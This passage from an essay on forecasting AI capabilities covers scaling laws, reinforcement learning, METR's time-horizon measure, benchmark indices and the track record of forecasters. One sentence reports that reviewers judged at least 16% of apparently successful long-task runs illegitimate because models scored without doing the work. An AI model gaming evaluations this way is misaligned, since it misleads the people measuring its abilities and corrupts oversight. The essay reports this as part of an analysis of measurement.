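The largest of these studies shows how much changes in method can matter. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected results for about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the best 2% of models exceeded. On four of six benchmarks, this score stayed almost the same from one period to the next, but on hard mathematics problems it kept rising. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated score on those problems rose from 3% to 94% between the start and end of the data, while on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, it rose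 from 15% to 52%.

A forecaster who knew only these models' sizes would have missed nearly all of their improvement in mathematics. Zhang and colleagues found that after pretraining, the models were already close to the limit on the knowledge test but far below it in mathematics, which later training improved much more.

### The slowdown of 2024 and 2025

In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor argued against forecasts that scaling would soon produce AGI. They pointed out that scaling laws predict perplexity, which users hardly care about, rather than abilities. New abilities had appeared as models grew, but no law guaranteed that more would follow. If models mostly learn tasks in their training data, extra data will stop helping once it contains no new tasks.

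Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that developers could find enough good text. YouTube holds about 150 billion minutes of video, but much of it is music, still images or game footage. They estimated that a full transcript would contain far fewer than the 15 trillion tokens Meta had already used to train Llama 3. They expected model-written text to fill particular gaps, not replace human writing. Customers also wanted cheaper models, which gave companies a reason to make them smaller. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that scaling might continue for a couple more orders of magnitude or might already be over, and that it had almost no chance of producing AGI by itself.

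Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" based on past trends. The best argument for his side was that language models had already done several of the things sceptics said they would never do. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who had been one of those sceptics, described his change of mind in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* in March 2025, a week before he joined Anthropic. He had believed that a program trained to predict the next token could never stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs. Carlini (2025) now wondered whether someone who had shown a trend across six orders of magnitude still had to prove that it would continue for three more, or whether the doubters had to explain why it would stop.

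At the time, the evidence seemed to favour the sceptics. OpenAI had just released GPT-4.5, a very large and expensive model, and Carlini judged it only slightly better than GPT-4 on essentially every benchmark. OpenAI wrote that it was "not a frontier model". Anthropic had still not released Claude 3.5 Opus, its largest model of that generation, which it had expected to release in late 2024.

According to loss figures that OpenAI published in 2026, GPT-4.5 had a slightly lower loss than GPT-4o, so the extra pretraining did reduce the error. But the lower loss brought disappointingly little improvement for the money. GPT-4.5 was also slow and expensive to run on the hardware of early 2025, which made it a poor candidate for the further training that was starting to transform smaller models.

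### Practice and longer answers

That further training was reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it to turn its model V3 into R1, which appeared in January 2025. As Carlini describes it, DeepSeek gave V3 many hard problems, and the training made V3 more likely to repeat approaches that led to right answers and less likely to repeat those that led to wrong ones. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning for its reasoning models o1 and o3.

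The method works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, 16 attempts will include at least one success 56% of the time. If it succeeds in 0.1% of attempts, 16 attempts will include a success less than 2% of the time, and the model will usually have no good example to learn from. Better pretraining can therefore matter even when it barely changes test scores, because it can raise a success rate from nearly zero to a level where the method works. Wei's team saw something similar in 2022, when prompting models to write out their reasoning helped with multi-step problems only above about 10^23 FLOP.

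Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer. A model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token it writes, so it can do more calculation by writing a long chain of reasoning before its answer. A developer can also have the model try a problem many times and keep an answer that passes a check.

The benefit of repeated attempts depends on why the model fails. Suppose it solves 20% of problems on the first try. If each attempt at each problem has an independent 20% chance of success, ten attempts will solve 89% of the problems. If the model always solves the same 20% and never solves the others, ten attempts will still solve only 20%. Real models fall in between. Krajewski and colleagues fitted this formula to results on HumanEval, a programming test:

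ln(−ln Q) = a + α ln C + β ln k + δ ln C ln k

Here Q is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, C is its training compute, and the researchers estimated the other four numbers from data. The last term lets the benefit of extra attempts differ between models, and in the data, models with more training compute benefited more. The researchers fitted the formula to results from smaller models making up to 32 attempts, and it predicted the held-out results with an average error of 2.8 percentage points.

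This is good evidence that the gain from repeated attempts can follow a regular pattern, but only over a modest range and only on problems whose answers can be checked automatically. A program can check code by running tests, but a lawyer with 32 drafts of a contract still has to find the best one. The formula also does not describe the effect of spending longer on a single chain of reasoning.

Forecasters have less evidence about reinforcement learning. The rise from 3% to 94% among models with 13 billion parameters shows that later training can greatly improve scores, but it combines the effects of several changes in method and does not show what resources each required. A score of 94% also leaves little room for improvement on that test.

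The fastest gains from reinforcement learning may not last, because it takes far more computation than pretraining to give a model the same amount of feedback. Pretraining corrects a model at every token, whereas in reinforcement learning the model may write 10,000 tokens and then receive a single mark of right or wrong, which contains at most one bit of information.

The early growth also came from a low starting point. A developer that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount 50-fold without buying more chips, by raising the share to half. After that, the compute used for reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as total training compute. A forecaster who extrapolated from the first two years of growth would mistake a one-time reallocation for a lasting trend.

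### Who was right?

Measured progress sped up after 2024, so people who thought models would get no better than GPT-4 were wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor have a more mixed record. They were right that lower perplexity did not guarantee more useful models, as the comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 showed. They also expected developers to keep using more training compute even while making models smaller.

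Narayanan and Kapoor even discussed a close relative of the method that worked, the self-play by which DeepMind's Go programs had improved. They thought programming might benefit from the same approach, but they expected such subjects to be exceptions. Mathematics and programming did improve the most, consistent with that view, and at the end of 2025 researchers still disagreed about how far the gains carried over to work that no program can check. But those two subjects turned out to matter a great deal, because software is one of the largest uses of AI and developers build the next model by writing software.

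The claim that scaling alone would not produce AGI remains untested, because no developer relied on scaling alone. GPT-4.5 also does not show that pretraining had reached its limit, since the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell much faster in 2026.

Those who expected scaling to continue were right about the result, but whether they were right about the cause depends on what they predicted. Anyone who expected each larger pretraining run to bring another leap was wrong about 2025. Aschenbrenner's forecast also counted on better algorithms and on techniques for making better use of what models had already learned, so it fits events better. Reinforcement learning and longer answers both use a lot of compute, which supports the broader belief that compute drives progress. But few people on either side predicted how developers would use that compute.

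The argument was hard to settle because the word "scaling" changed meaning during it. In 2020 research, scaling meant adding parameters, text and compute to pretraining, and success meant a lower loss. By 2025 people also used the word for reinforcement learning and for computation at answer time, and they measured success by benchmark scores.

Someone who said in 2024 that scaling would continue could therefore have meant any of several things. If they meant that more pretraining would keep lowering the loss, they were right. If they meant that the next very large pretraining run would be as big an improvement as GPT-4 had been, GPT-4.5 counts against them. If they meant that developers would find some way to turn more compute into better models, they were also right, but almost nothing short of a complete halt could have proved them wrong. A forecast that scaling will stop is also hard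 to disprove, because the forecaster can always attribute later progress to something else.

A forecaster can avoid this by naming the kind of compute, the measure of success and the date. For example, a later test could settle the claim that "a model with ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4 and no reinforcement learning will solve half of these problems by the end of 2025." But such a narrow claim is less useful to someone who wants to know how capable AI will be, because developers can switch methods when one becomes too expensive.

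Precedents for such switches are mixed. Narayanan and Kapoor cited processor clock speeds, which had risen for decades and then levelled off in the 2000s with no warning in the trend. Yet computers kept getting more powerful, because manufacturers put several processors on each chip. Vacuum tubes had physical limits too, and transistors replaced them. Passenger aircraft, by contrast, have not become faster since the 1970s. Carlini also cites the American space programme, whose share of the federal budget grew about 40-fold in its first seven years. A few years later it had halved, and the Moon landings ended in 1972.

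These cases show that a technology can keep improving after the method behind its early progress stops yielding gains, but nobody has counted how often that happens. Forecasters can use measured curves to estimate how much improvement remains in pretraining or repeated attempts, at least over a modest range. They have no such curve for estimating the chance that researchers will find another method in time when those gains run out.

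## How much will AI improve on a measured scale next year?

A forecaster can extend a curve of overall performance without knowing which method will produce the next improvement. METR's time horizon is the best-known curve of this kind, and it kept rising while developers moved from larger pretraining runs to reinforcement learning and longer answers. The curve has no theory behind it, so the case for extending it depends on how regular it has been and how well similar extrapolations have worked.

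### How METR measures time horizon

The measure comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025). METR hires experienced people to do self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it times them. The human time for most tasks is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. An AI agent, which is a model with tools for running code and reading files, then tries each task six times, and a program marks the results. METR fits a curve to them:

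chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^α)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon (the value of t at which it succeeds half the time), and α sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of two hours and an α of 0.9 has a 65% chance of success on a one-hour task, 35% on a four-hour task and 22% on an eight-hour task. It reaches 80% only on tasks of about 26 minutes or less.

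The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent runs, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. It also averages over very uneven results. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are also new to each task, so they resemble freelancers more than employees who know the code.

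The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, and it has grown faster since. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) calculated shorter doubling times for 2024 and 2025 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's fit for the period after 2023, which as of October 2026 had a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days for the doubling time. The latest figure is from METR's November 2026 update, reported in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

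| Period or update | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| After 2023, as fitted in October 2026 | 129 days | 7.1-fold |
| Update of November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

METR's estimates of how fast time horizons grow are more dependable than its estimates of any one model's horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in those human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, or about five months of progress at a doubling time of 129 days.

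An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the growth rate, but an error that varies with task length would. For example, if METR happened to hire better programmers for the harder tasks, it would have underestimated how long those tasks take an ordinary programmer. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

### When models outgrew the tasks

METR needs tasks that a model sometimes fails, and by 2026 it was running short of them. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 98% of the time on the 82 tasks that take people less than four minutes, so those tasks added almost no information, as *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* pointed out. The estimate therefore depended on the long tasks. METR's January 2026 task set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but human times had been measured for only five of them and estimated for the rest (METR, 2026).

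The longest tasks had other problems. According to Metavert, reviewers checked apparently successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% illegitimate, because the model had found a way to score without doing the work. METR also lowered its figure for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 12 after finding a mistake in its fitting method. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

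Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview a month earlier, on 7 April, two months after Opus 4.6. It also published results on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). If the trend breaks at Opus 4.6, the index rose 15.7 points per year before the break and 67.4 points per year after it, 4.28 times as fast. If the break is one model earlier, at Opus 4.5, the later rate was only 1.86 times the earlier one. The two ratios differ so much because very few models came after either break, so Mythos Preview largely determined the new slope.

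Predictions of Claude Mythos's time horizon differed widely. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* used the larger speed-up, which implied 8.6 months of ordinary progress in two months. With a doubling time of three months, that gives 12 × 2^(8.6 ÷ 3), or about 87 hours. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) predicted about 16 hours from the relation between benchmark scores and time horizons in 14 earlier reasoning models. Extending METR's trend by two months gives nearly the same answer, 12 × 2^(61 ÷ 129), or about 17 hours. METR could not tell which prediction was right, because both were at or beyond the limit of what its tasks could measure.

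Later evidence counts against a lasting change of pace. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, returned to the earlier trend on Anthropic's index. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had already judged Mythos Preview a likely outlier. It had also calculated that if the horizon kept doubling every month, by the end of 2026 models would complete tasks that take a person more than 11,000 hours, or over five years of full-time work. METR's November update, which used a new set of longer tasks, found that leading models could complete tasks that take a person about one working week. Monthly doubling clearly did not happen, though a one-off jump in April is still possible.

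That update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), whose full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Most of the human completion times in the new task set are estimates. METR also added tasks that need judgement and that no program can mark. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal reports some improvement on this task, since METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas every model a year earlier was clearly below it. There are too few of these judgement tasks to fit a trend.

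### Testing extrapolation on past technologies

METR's curve is a single case. *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), by J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond, provides a reference class for it. Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, including computer chips, solar panels and industrial chemicals. They analysed only the 53 that had clearly improved, so their results do not give the chance that a technology will fail to improve at all.

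They tested extrapolation by hindcasting, which means making a forecast from a past date using only the data available by then. They averaged the five most recent yearly changes in a technology's cost, measured on a logarithmic scale, and extended that average over the following years. Then they compared the forecasts with the actual costs, moved the starting date forward by a year and repeated the test.

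Their simplest model treats each year's change as a constant trend plus a random shock. If K is the standard deviation of the yearly changes, a forecast made τ years ahead has two sources of error. The shocks of the coming years add up, which contributes K²τ to the variance. The forecaster also has to estimate the trend from only m past changes, so the estimate has a variance of K²/m. Extending the trend over τ years multiplies that error by τ and its variance by τ². Together:

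variance of the forecast error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The second term is larger than the first when τ is greater than m. In a ten-year forecast based on six years of data, error in the estimated trend therefore adds more uncertainty than future surprises do.

In METR's data, for example, the longest measured horizon at the end of 2025 was about five hours. A forecaster with six yearly changes (m = 6) and a doubling time of seven months would expect 1.71 doublings in the next year. If we assume that yearly growth varied with a standard deviation of 0.7 doublings, the forecast's variance for one year ahead is 0.49 × (1 + 1/6) = 0.57, and its standard deviation is 0.76 doublings. An 80% range extends 1.28 standard deviations each way, or about one doubling. The forecast for the end of 2026 is therefore about 16 hours, with a range of 8 to 32.

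For five years ahead, the same calculation gives a standard deviation of 2.1 doublings. The central forecast is 1,900 hours, with a range of about 290 to 12,500. That range spans from a two-month project to six years of work, whereas the one-year range is narrow enough to be useful for planning.

Leading models reached about 40 hours in November 2026, which is above the one-year range. Even with a sound method, that should happen one time in ten. But the seven-month trend was probably already out of date, and choosing the right period for measuring the trend mattered more than the formula. The 135-day doubling time that Greenblatt had calculated in August 2025 would have given a central forecast of about 32 hours and a range of roughly 17 to 64.

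Farmer and Lafond found that the sizes of real errors matched their theory well once they accounted for the tendency of unusually good years to be followed by other good years, which makes long-range errors larger than the simple formula implies. This record is a reliable basis for forecasting the costs of improving technologies a few years ahead. AI benchmark scores have also risen steadily, but unlike costs in dollars, they may not keep the same meaning as they change.

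### Has progress accelerated?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) used a form of hindcasting to test whether forecasters should still use the long-run trend. It examined four measures: METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale; the ECI; an index of several mathematics benchmarks; and WeirdML, a test in which a model gets only five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools.

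Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each, ranging from the slowest, a straight line, to the fastest, a hyperbola of the form a + b/(t₀ − t), which goes to infinity at the date t₀. The team fitted each curve to the earlier models, measured how well it predicted later ones, then added one more model to the fitted data and repeated the test. Its main score was the average error on models released within the next six months. Testing on unseen data matters because a flexible curve can fit almost any past data and still predict badly.

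Three of the four measures had accelerated. The best predictor across them was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers had not trained their models for WeirdML's restricted conditions, but it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change.

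The test supports using the recent trend to forecast six months or a year ahead. It can't support forecasts much further out, because several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well. A pair of lines and a hyperbola can give nearly the same forecast for the next six months but very different ones for 2029. Hindcasting also would not have predicted the break in 2024, because nobody could have drawn the line for reasoning models before such models existed.

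Progress may have accelerated again since then. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times), according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Outsiders cannot check this estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

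### Scales without equal units

Any claim that progress has accelerated assumes that a step at the top of the scale is as big as a step at the bottom. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability meets this condition. One degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the scale. But if one student gets six questions out of ten right and another gets four, it would be absurd to call the first 50% better at mathematics.

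The ECI shows where its units come from. It assigns each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and it assumes that

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. If α is 1, a model that scores 27% is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, a model that scores 50% is level with it, and a model that scores 88% is two units above. The formula therefore treats the rise from 50% to 88% as twice as large as the rise from 27% to 50%. Lewis points out that other S-shaped curves fit the data about as well and would space the models differently.

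METR's scale has a natural unit, the hour, but treating hours as capability gives strange results. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had 719, so in minutes this one upgrade was a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress combined. On a logarithmic scale it was 1.3 doublings, a good but unremarkable step. Lewis found that each additional six percentage points on METR's task set corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon, so the same results can look like steady progress in percentage points or explosive growth in hours.

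Doublings of the time horizon are not all equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that they were. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

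Lewis also suspects that the acceleration of 2024 came partly from the tests. Many new benchmarks appeared that year, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and on average they separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. If models improved at a constant rate but were measured first on the older tests and then on the newer ones, their measured progress would speed up. METR's task set similarly combines very short tasks with longer ones, and scores began to rise faster at about the point where models moved from the short tasks to the longer ones. WeirdML is a single test with no such transition, and it showed no acceleration.

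Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, because a real improvement from reasoning models would produce much the same pattern. A measure that does not depend on benchmarks could help separate the explanations. OpenAI's published pretraining loss is one, but its decline sped up in 2026, not 2024, and it does not reflect the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. The 2024 break is therefore less certain than the agreement among Epoch AI's three measures suggests.

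The objection matters much less for a forecast of a test score. Someone who predicts that a model will score 90% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, need not assume that 90% represents twice the capability of 45%. The forecaster can use whichever scale best predicts unseen scores. The objection also has little effect on comparisons of which model is better, although the answer can depend on the subject. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but lost by 164 to 167 on software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

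The lack of equal units does the most harm when a score is converted into practical usefulness. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR's scale with data from OpenAI and Google on work that their employees gave to models. At an 80% success rate, the horizon on this work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

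That ratio appears not to be constant, so a forecaster can't just divide by it. Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. The comparison is rough, because Naam derived the METR figures from the models' ECI scores, and some of the employees' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Similar evidence comes from a smaller test that Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* That test gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores.

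### How forecasts of AI scores have fared

The oldest large set of scored forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with superforecasters and subject experts. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) compares the XPT's near-term forecasts with the results. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Across this question and three benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts.

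The same people expected too much of some climate technologies, so they did not underestimate technology in general. In 2022 they also had little to extrapolate from, since ChatGPT did not exist yet and some of the tests were only a year or two old.

Forecasters did much better over a single year. At the end of 2024 the website AI Digest asked people to predict benchmark scores for the end of 2025, and 421 replied. Epoch AI published the results:

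| Benchmark | What it tests | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

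Soon after the survey opened, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the FrontierMath score to 24% and the SWE-bench Verified score to 71.7%. Only some respondents knew this. The median forecasts for FrontierMath and RE-Bench were almost exactly right, and the median for SWE-bench Verified was too high. The largest error was on Cybench, where the median respondent expected a gain of 27 points and the actual gain was 47. Some respondents had reasoned that the test was hard instead of extrapolating from its past scores, and others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores in hacking.

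Most respondents were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. That half forecast the benchmarks one year ahead about as accurately as those who expected it later.

The *State of AI Report*, published each year by the investor Nathan Benaich, grades its own predictions from the year before. The 2024 edition predicted that an open model would beat OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tests and that investment in humanoid robots would tail off. The 2025 edition marked the first correct, because DeepSeek's R1 had done it, and the second wrong. Publishing the misses is good practice, but the report gives no probabilities, so readers cannot tell whether Benaich was overconfident. Many predictions also concern deals, laws and products rather than scores.

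Forecasts for 2026 were much too low. Todd joined the LEAP forecasting panel in August 2025 and predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. Most panellists expected less, but models had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, and models reached 53% a year early. For the 80% time horizon at the end of 2026, most of the panel expected three hours and Todd predicted six. Models reached three hours in April.

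Todd compared several groups' forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He suggests that when a company leader said something would happen in six months, readers should have expected it to take six to 18. Todd chose which forecasts to compare and did not score them on a common scale, so the ranking is informative but rough.

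He traces his errors to two mistakes. He could not tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often predicted something halfway between it and the older one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as equal to one from 10% to 12%, when in steady progress it is more like one from 10% to 20%.

On FrontierMath, the choice of starting point affects the forecast much more than the choice of scale. The odds of a correct answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) rose 2.2-fold as the score went from o3's 24% to 40.7% a year later. Another 2.2-fold rise would have given 60% at the end of 2026, and adding the same number of percentage points again would have given 57%. But someone who started from the 2% recorded just before o3 would have seen the odds rise 34-fold and predicted 96%. That is close to what happened, but only by luck, because one past change can't show how much the changes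 vary.

New benchmarks have no past scores to extrapolate. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest section, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026, according to QbitAI (2026) in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. In March 2026 leading models scored under 1%, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to results Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

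A forecaster could treat earlier benchmarks as a reference class and measure how long scores on each took to rise from near zero to near 100%. These cases suggest one or two years, sometimes less. But they are among the most famous benchmarks, which developers have the strongest reasons to work on, so scores probably rose faster than they would on an average test.

### Direction, speed and confidence

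Nearly all the forecasters in these surveys expected scores to rise, and the few who expected them to level off were wrong. A straight trend line gets the direction right in most years, so forecasters deserve little credit for doing the same.

Errors about speed were much more common, and most were underestimates, but some people expected too much. Greenblatt thought it plausible that models would reach an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025, but they fell well short. *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than has occurred, and its authors estimate that events have moved at 70 to 90% of the pace it predicted. Both forecasts came from people who already expected very rapid progress, and both missed by less than the superforecasters did on mathematics.

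A forecaster can be wrong about the speed of progress without being overconfident, if the stated range is wide enough. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra's median prediction for the end of the year was a time horizon of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and she wrote a post titled *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. By November, leading models were at about a working week, near the top of her range, so the range was reasonable even though her median was too low.

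The superforecasters were also too confident when they gave the Olympiad gold medal a 2.3% chance. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for that forecast is 3.8 points, compared with 2.5 for the experts' 8.6% and 0.7 for someone who had no idea and said 50%. A few penalties that large can outweigh many good forecasts.

It takes many forecasts to measure overconfidence. Todd reports that three of his five formal predictions fell within his stated ranges. If those were 80% ranges, a calibrated forecaster would do that badly about a quarter of the time. But in both misses he predicted much slower progress than occurred, which suggests he misjudged the trend and didn't just set his ranges too narrow.

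### Should the next forecast be higher?

If forecasters have usually been too low, whether they should raise their next forecast depends on why they were too low. For a model with a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026, the older doubling time of seven months gives a forecast of about 130 hours a year later. A doubling time of 129 days gives about 280 hours, and 3.6 months gives about 400. Switching from seven months to 129 days therefore more than doubles the forecast. The fast progress of 2025 and 2026 made the 129-day trend steeper, so adding a further correction for having underestimated those years would count the same evidence twice.

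A further upward correction makes sense only for a forecaster who used the recent trend and still guessed too low several times. Todd writes that his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected his two mistakes at the end of 2025. He now suspects that his revenue forecast for 2026 is too high, so for him, at least, past underestimates are a poor guide to the next error.

The record also contains less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests, because nearly all of them depended on the same few developments, above all how well reinforcement learning would work. If ten forecasters each had an independent 50% chance of being too low, all ten would be too low about once in 1,000 times, whereas if the success of reinforcement learning alone decided the result, all ten would be too low half the time. Publicity may also exaggerate how often forecasts were too low, because a surprising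 result prompts people to write about what they got wrong.

Forecasters still have good reason to allow more room above the central forecast than below it. Progress has sped up at least once since 2023 and perhaps twice, and Farmer and Lafond's finding about runs of good years suggests that a fast period is somewhat more likely than not to continue. But developers can raise reinforcement learning's share of their compute only once, and if that gain ran out in 2027, a forecast that allowed only for faster-than-expected progress would not cover the slowdown.

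Using only recent data has a drawback too, because it widens the forecast range. Restricting the trend to the years since 2023 leaves about three yearly changes instead of six. If K is still 0.7 doublings, the variance formula gives an 80% range of about 140 to 580 hours for November 2027, only slightly wider in proportion than with six. For a forecast five years ahead, the top of the range would be nearly 100 times the bottom, compared with about 43 times with six yearly changes.

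It may also be impossible to check such a forecast when the date arrives. To time three people on each of 20 tasks that each take 280 hours, METR would have to pay for 16,800 hours of skilled work, more than eight years of full-time work for one person. If METR estimates the human times instead, an error of the size ErnestScribbler considered could move a result from 280 hours, which is inside the forecast range, to 120 or 640, which are outside it.

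## When will AI match human experts, and will it speed up its own progress?

Extending the curve of time horizons gives a value for every future year, but nobody has established which value would match a human expert. The threshold might be tasks that take a person a month or several years, or it might not depend on task length at all. Any forecast date for human-level AI also has to allow for discoveries that researchers have not yet made.

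### What would count

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than the human would cost. Other forecasters avoid defining intelligence and ask when the economy will grow much faster. Even one person's forecast can depend on which question is asked, as Erdil and Barnett, then researchers at Epoch AI, showed when they compared their views in 2025.

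Matthew Barnett's median estimate for when economic growth would exceed 5% a year, sustained for a couple of years, was 10 to 15 years away. His median for 30% growth was 20 years or slightly more, largely because he was only 70 to 80% sure that cheap AI as good as people at everything would cause such growth. Ege Erdil's median for 5% growth was about 35 years. He thought that most jobs depended on ordinary competence, such as carrying out a plan and adapting when it goes wrong, and that models had improved at this much more slowly than at mathematics; in early 2025, for example, Claude had needed 72 hours to get out of a cave in a Pokémon game.

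Erdil said revenue was the evidence that had influenced him most. In 2023 he suggested that leading AI companies might be earning $30 billion to $100 billion a year by 2033. OpenAI and Anthropic reached a combined annualised revenue of $100 billion in July 2026, so by his own standard he has reason to move his forecasts earlier.

The definition may also shift as models improve. Evans suspects that people will say some later model is only software, not AGI, as they did with earlier achievements. He adds that experts disagree about whether language models can reach AGI through scaling or whether AI still needs "an unknown number of unknown further breakthroughs".

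### Can anyone predict a discovery?

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends strongly on the growth of knowledge. No scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow, he reasoned, since people cannot know a discovery before they make it. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated the point with someone in the Stone Age who predicts the invention of the wheel. To make the prediction, this person has to explain what a wheel is, and has then already invented it.

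The same argument applies if human-level AI needs a new way for models to learn from experience. A forecaster who could describe the method in enough detail to know it worked would already have it.

But Popper's argument concerns what people will discover, and a forecast can give a date without describing the discoveries. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, predicted ten years of steady growth in the number of components on a chip. His forecast held up well, though he didn't know all the techniques engineers would use. Farmer and Lafond's tests on past technologies also worked without describing the inventions that lowered costs. When progress consists of many small discoveries, the lucky and unlucky ones partly cancel out, and the overall rate can be predictable. Popper himself accepted that social scientists could predict what would happen under stated conditions.

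It is much harder to predict when a single discovery will happen. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction within days, and a team in Chicago ran the first reactor nine years later. Nobody in 1933 had grounds for estimating how long a reactor would take. Physicists could make sensible estimates only after chemists found in 1938 that uranium could split.

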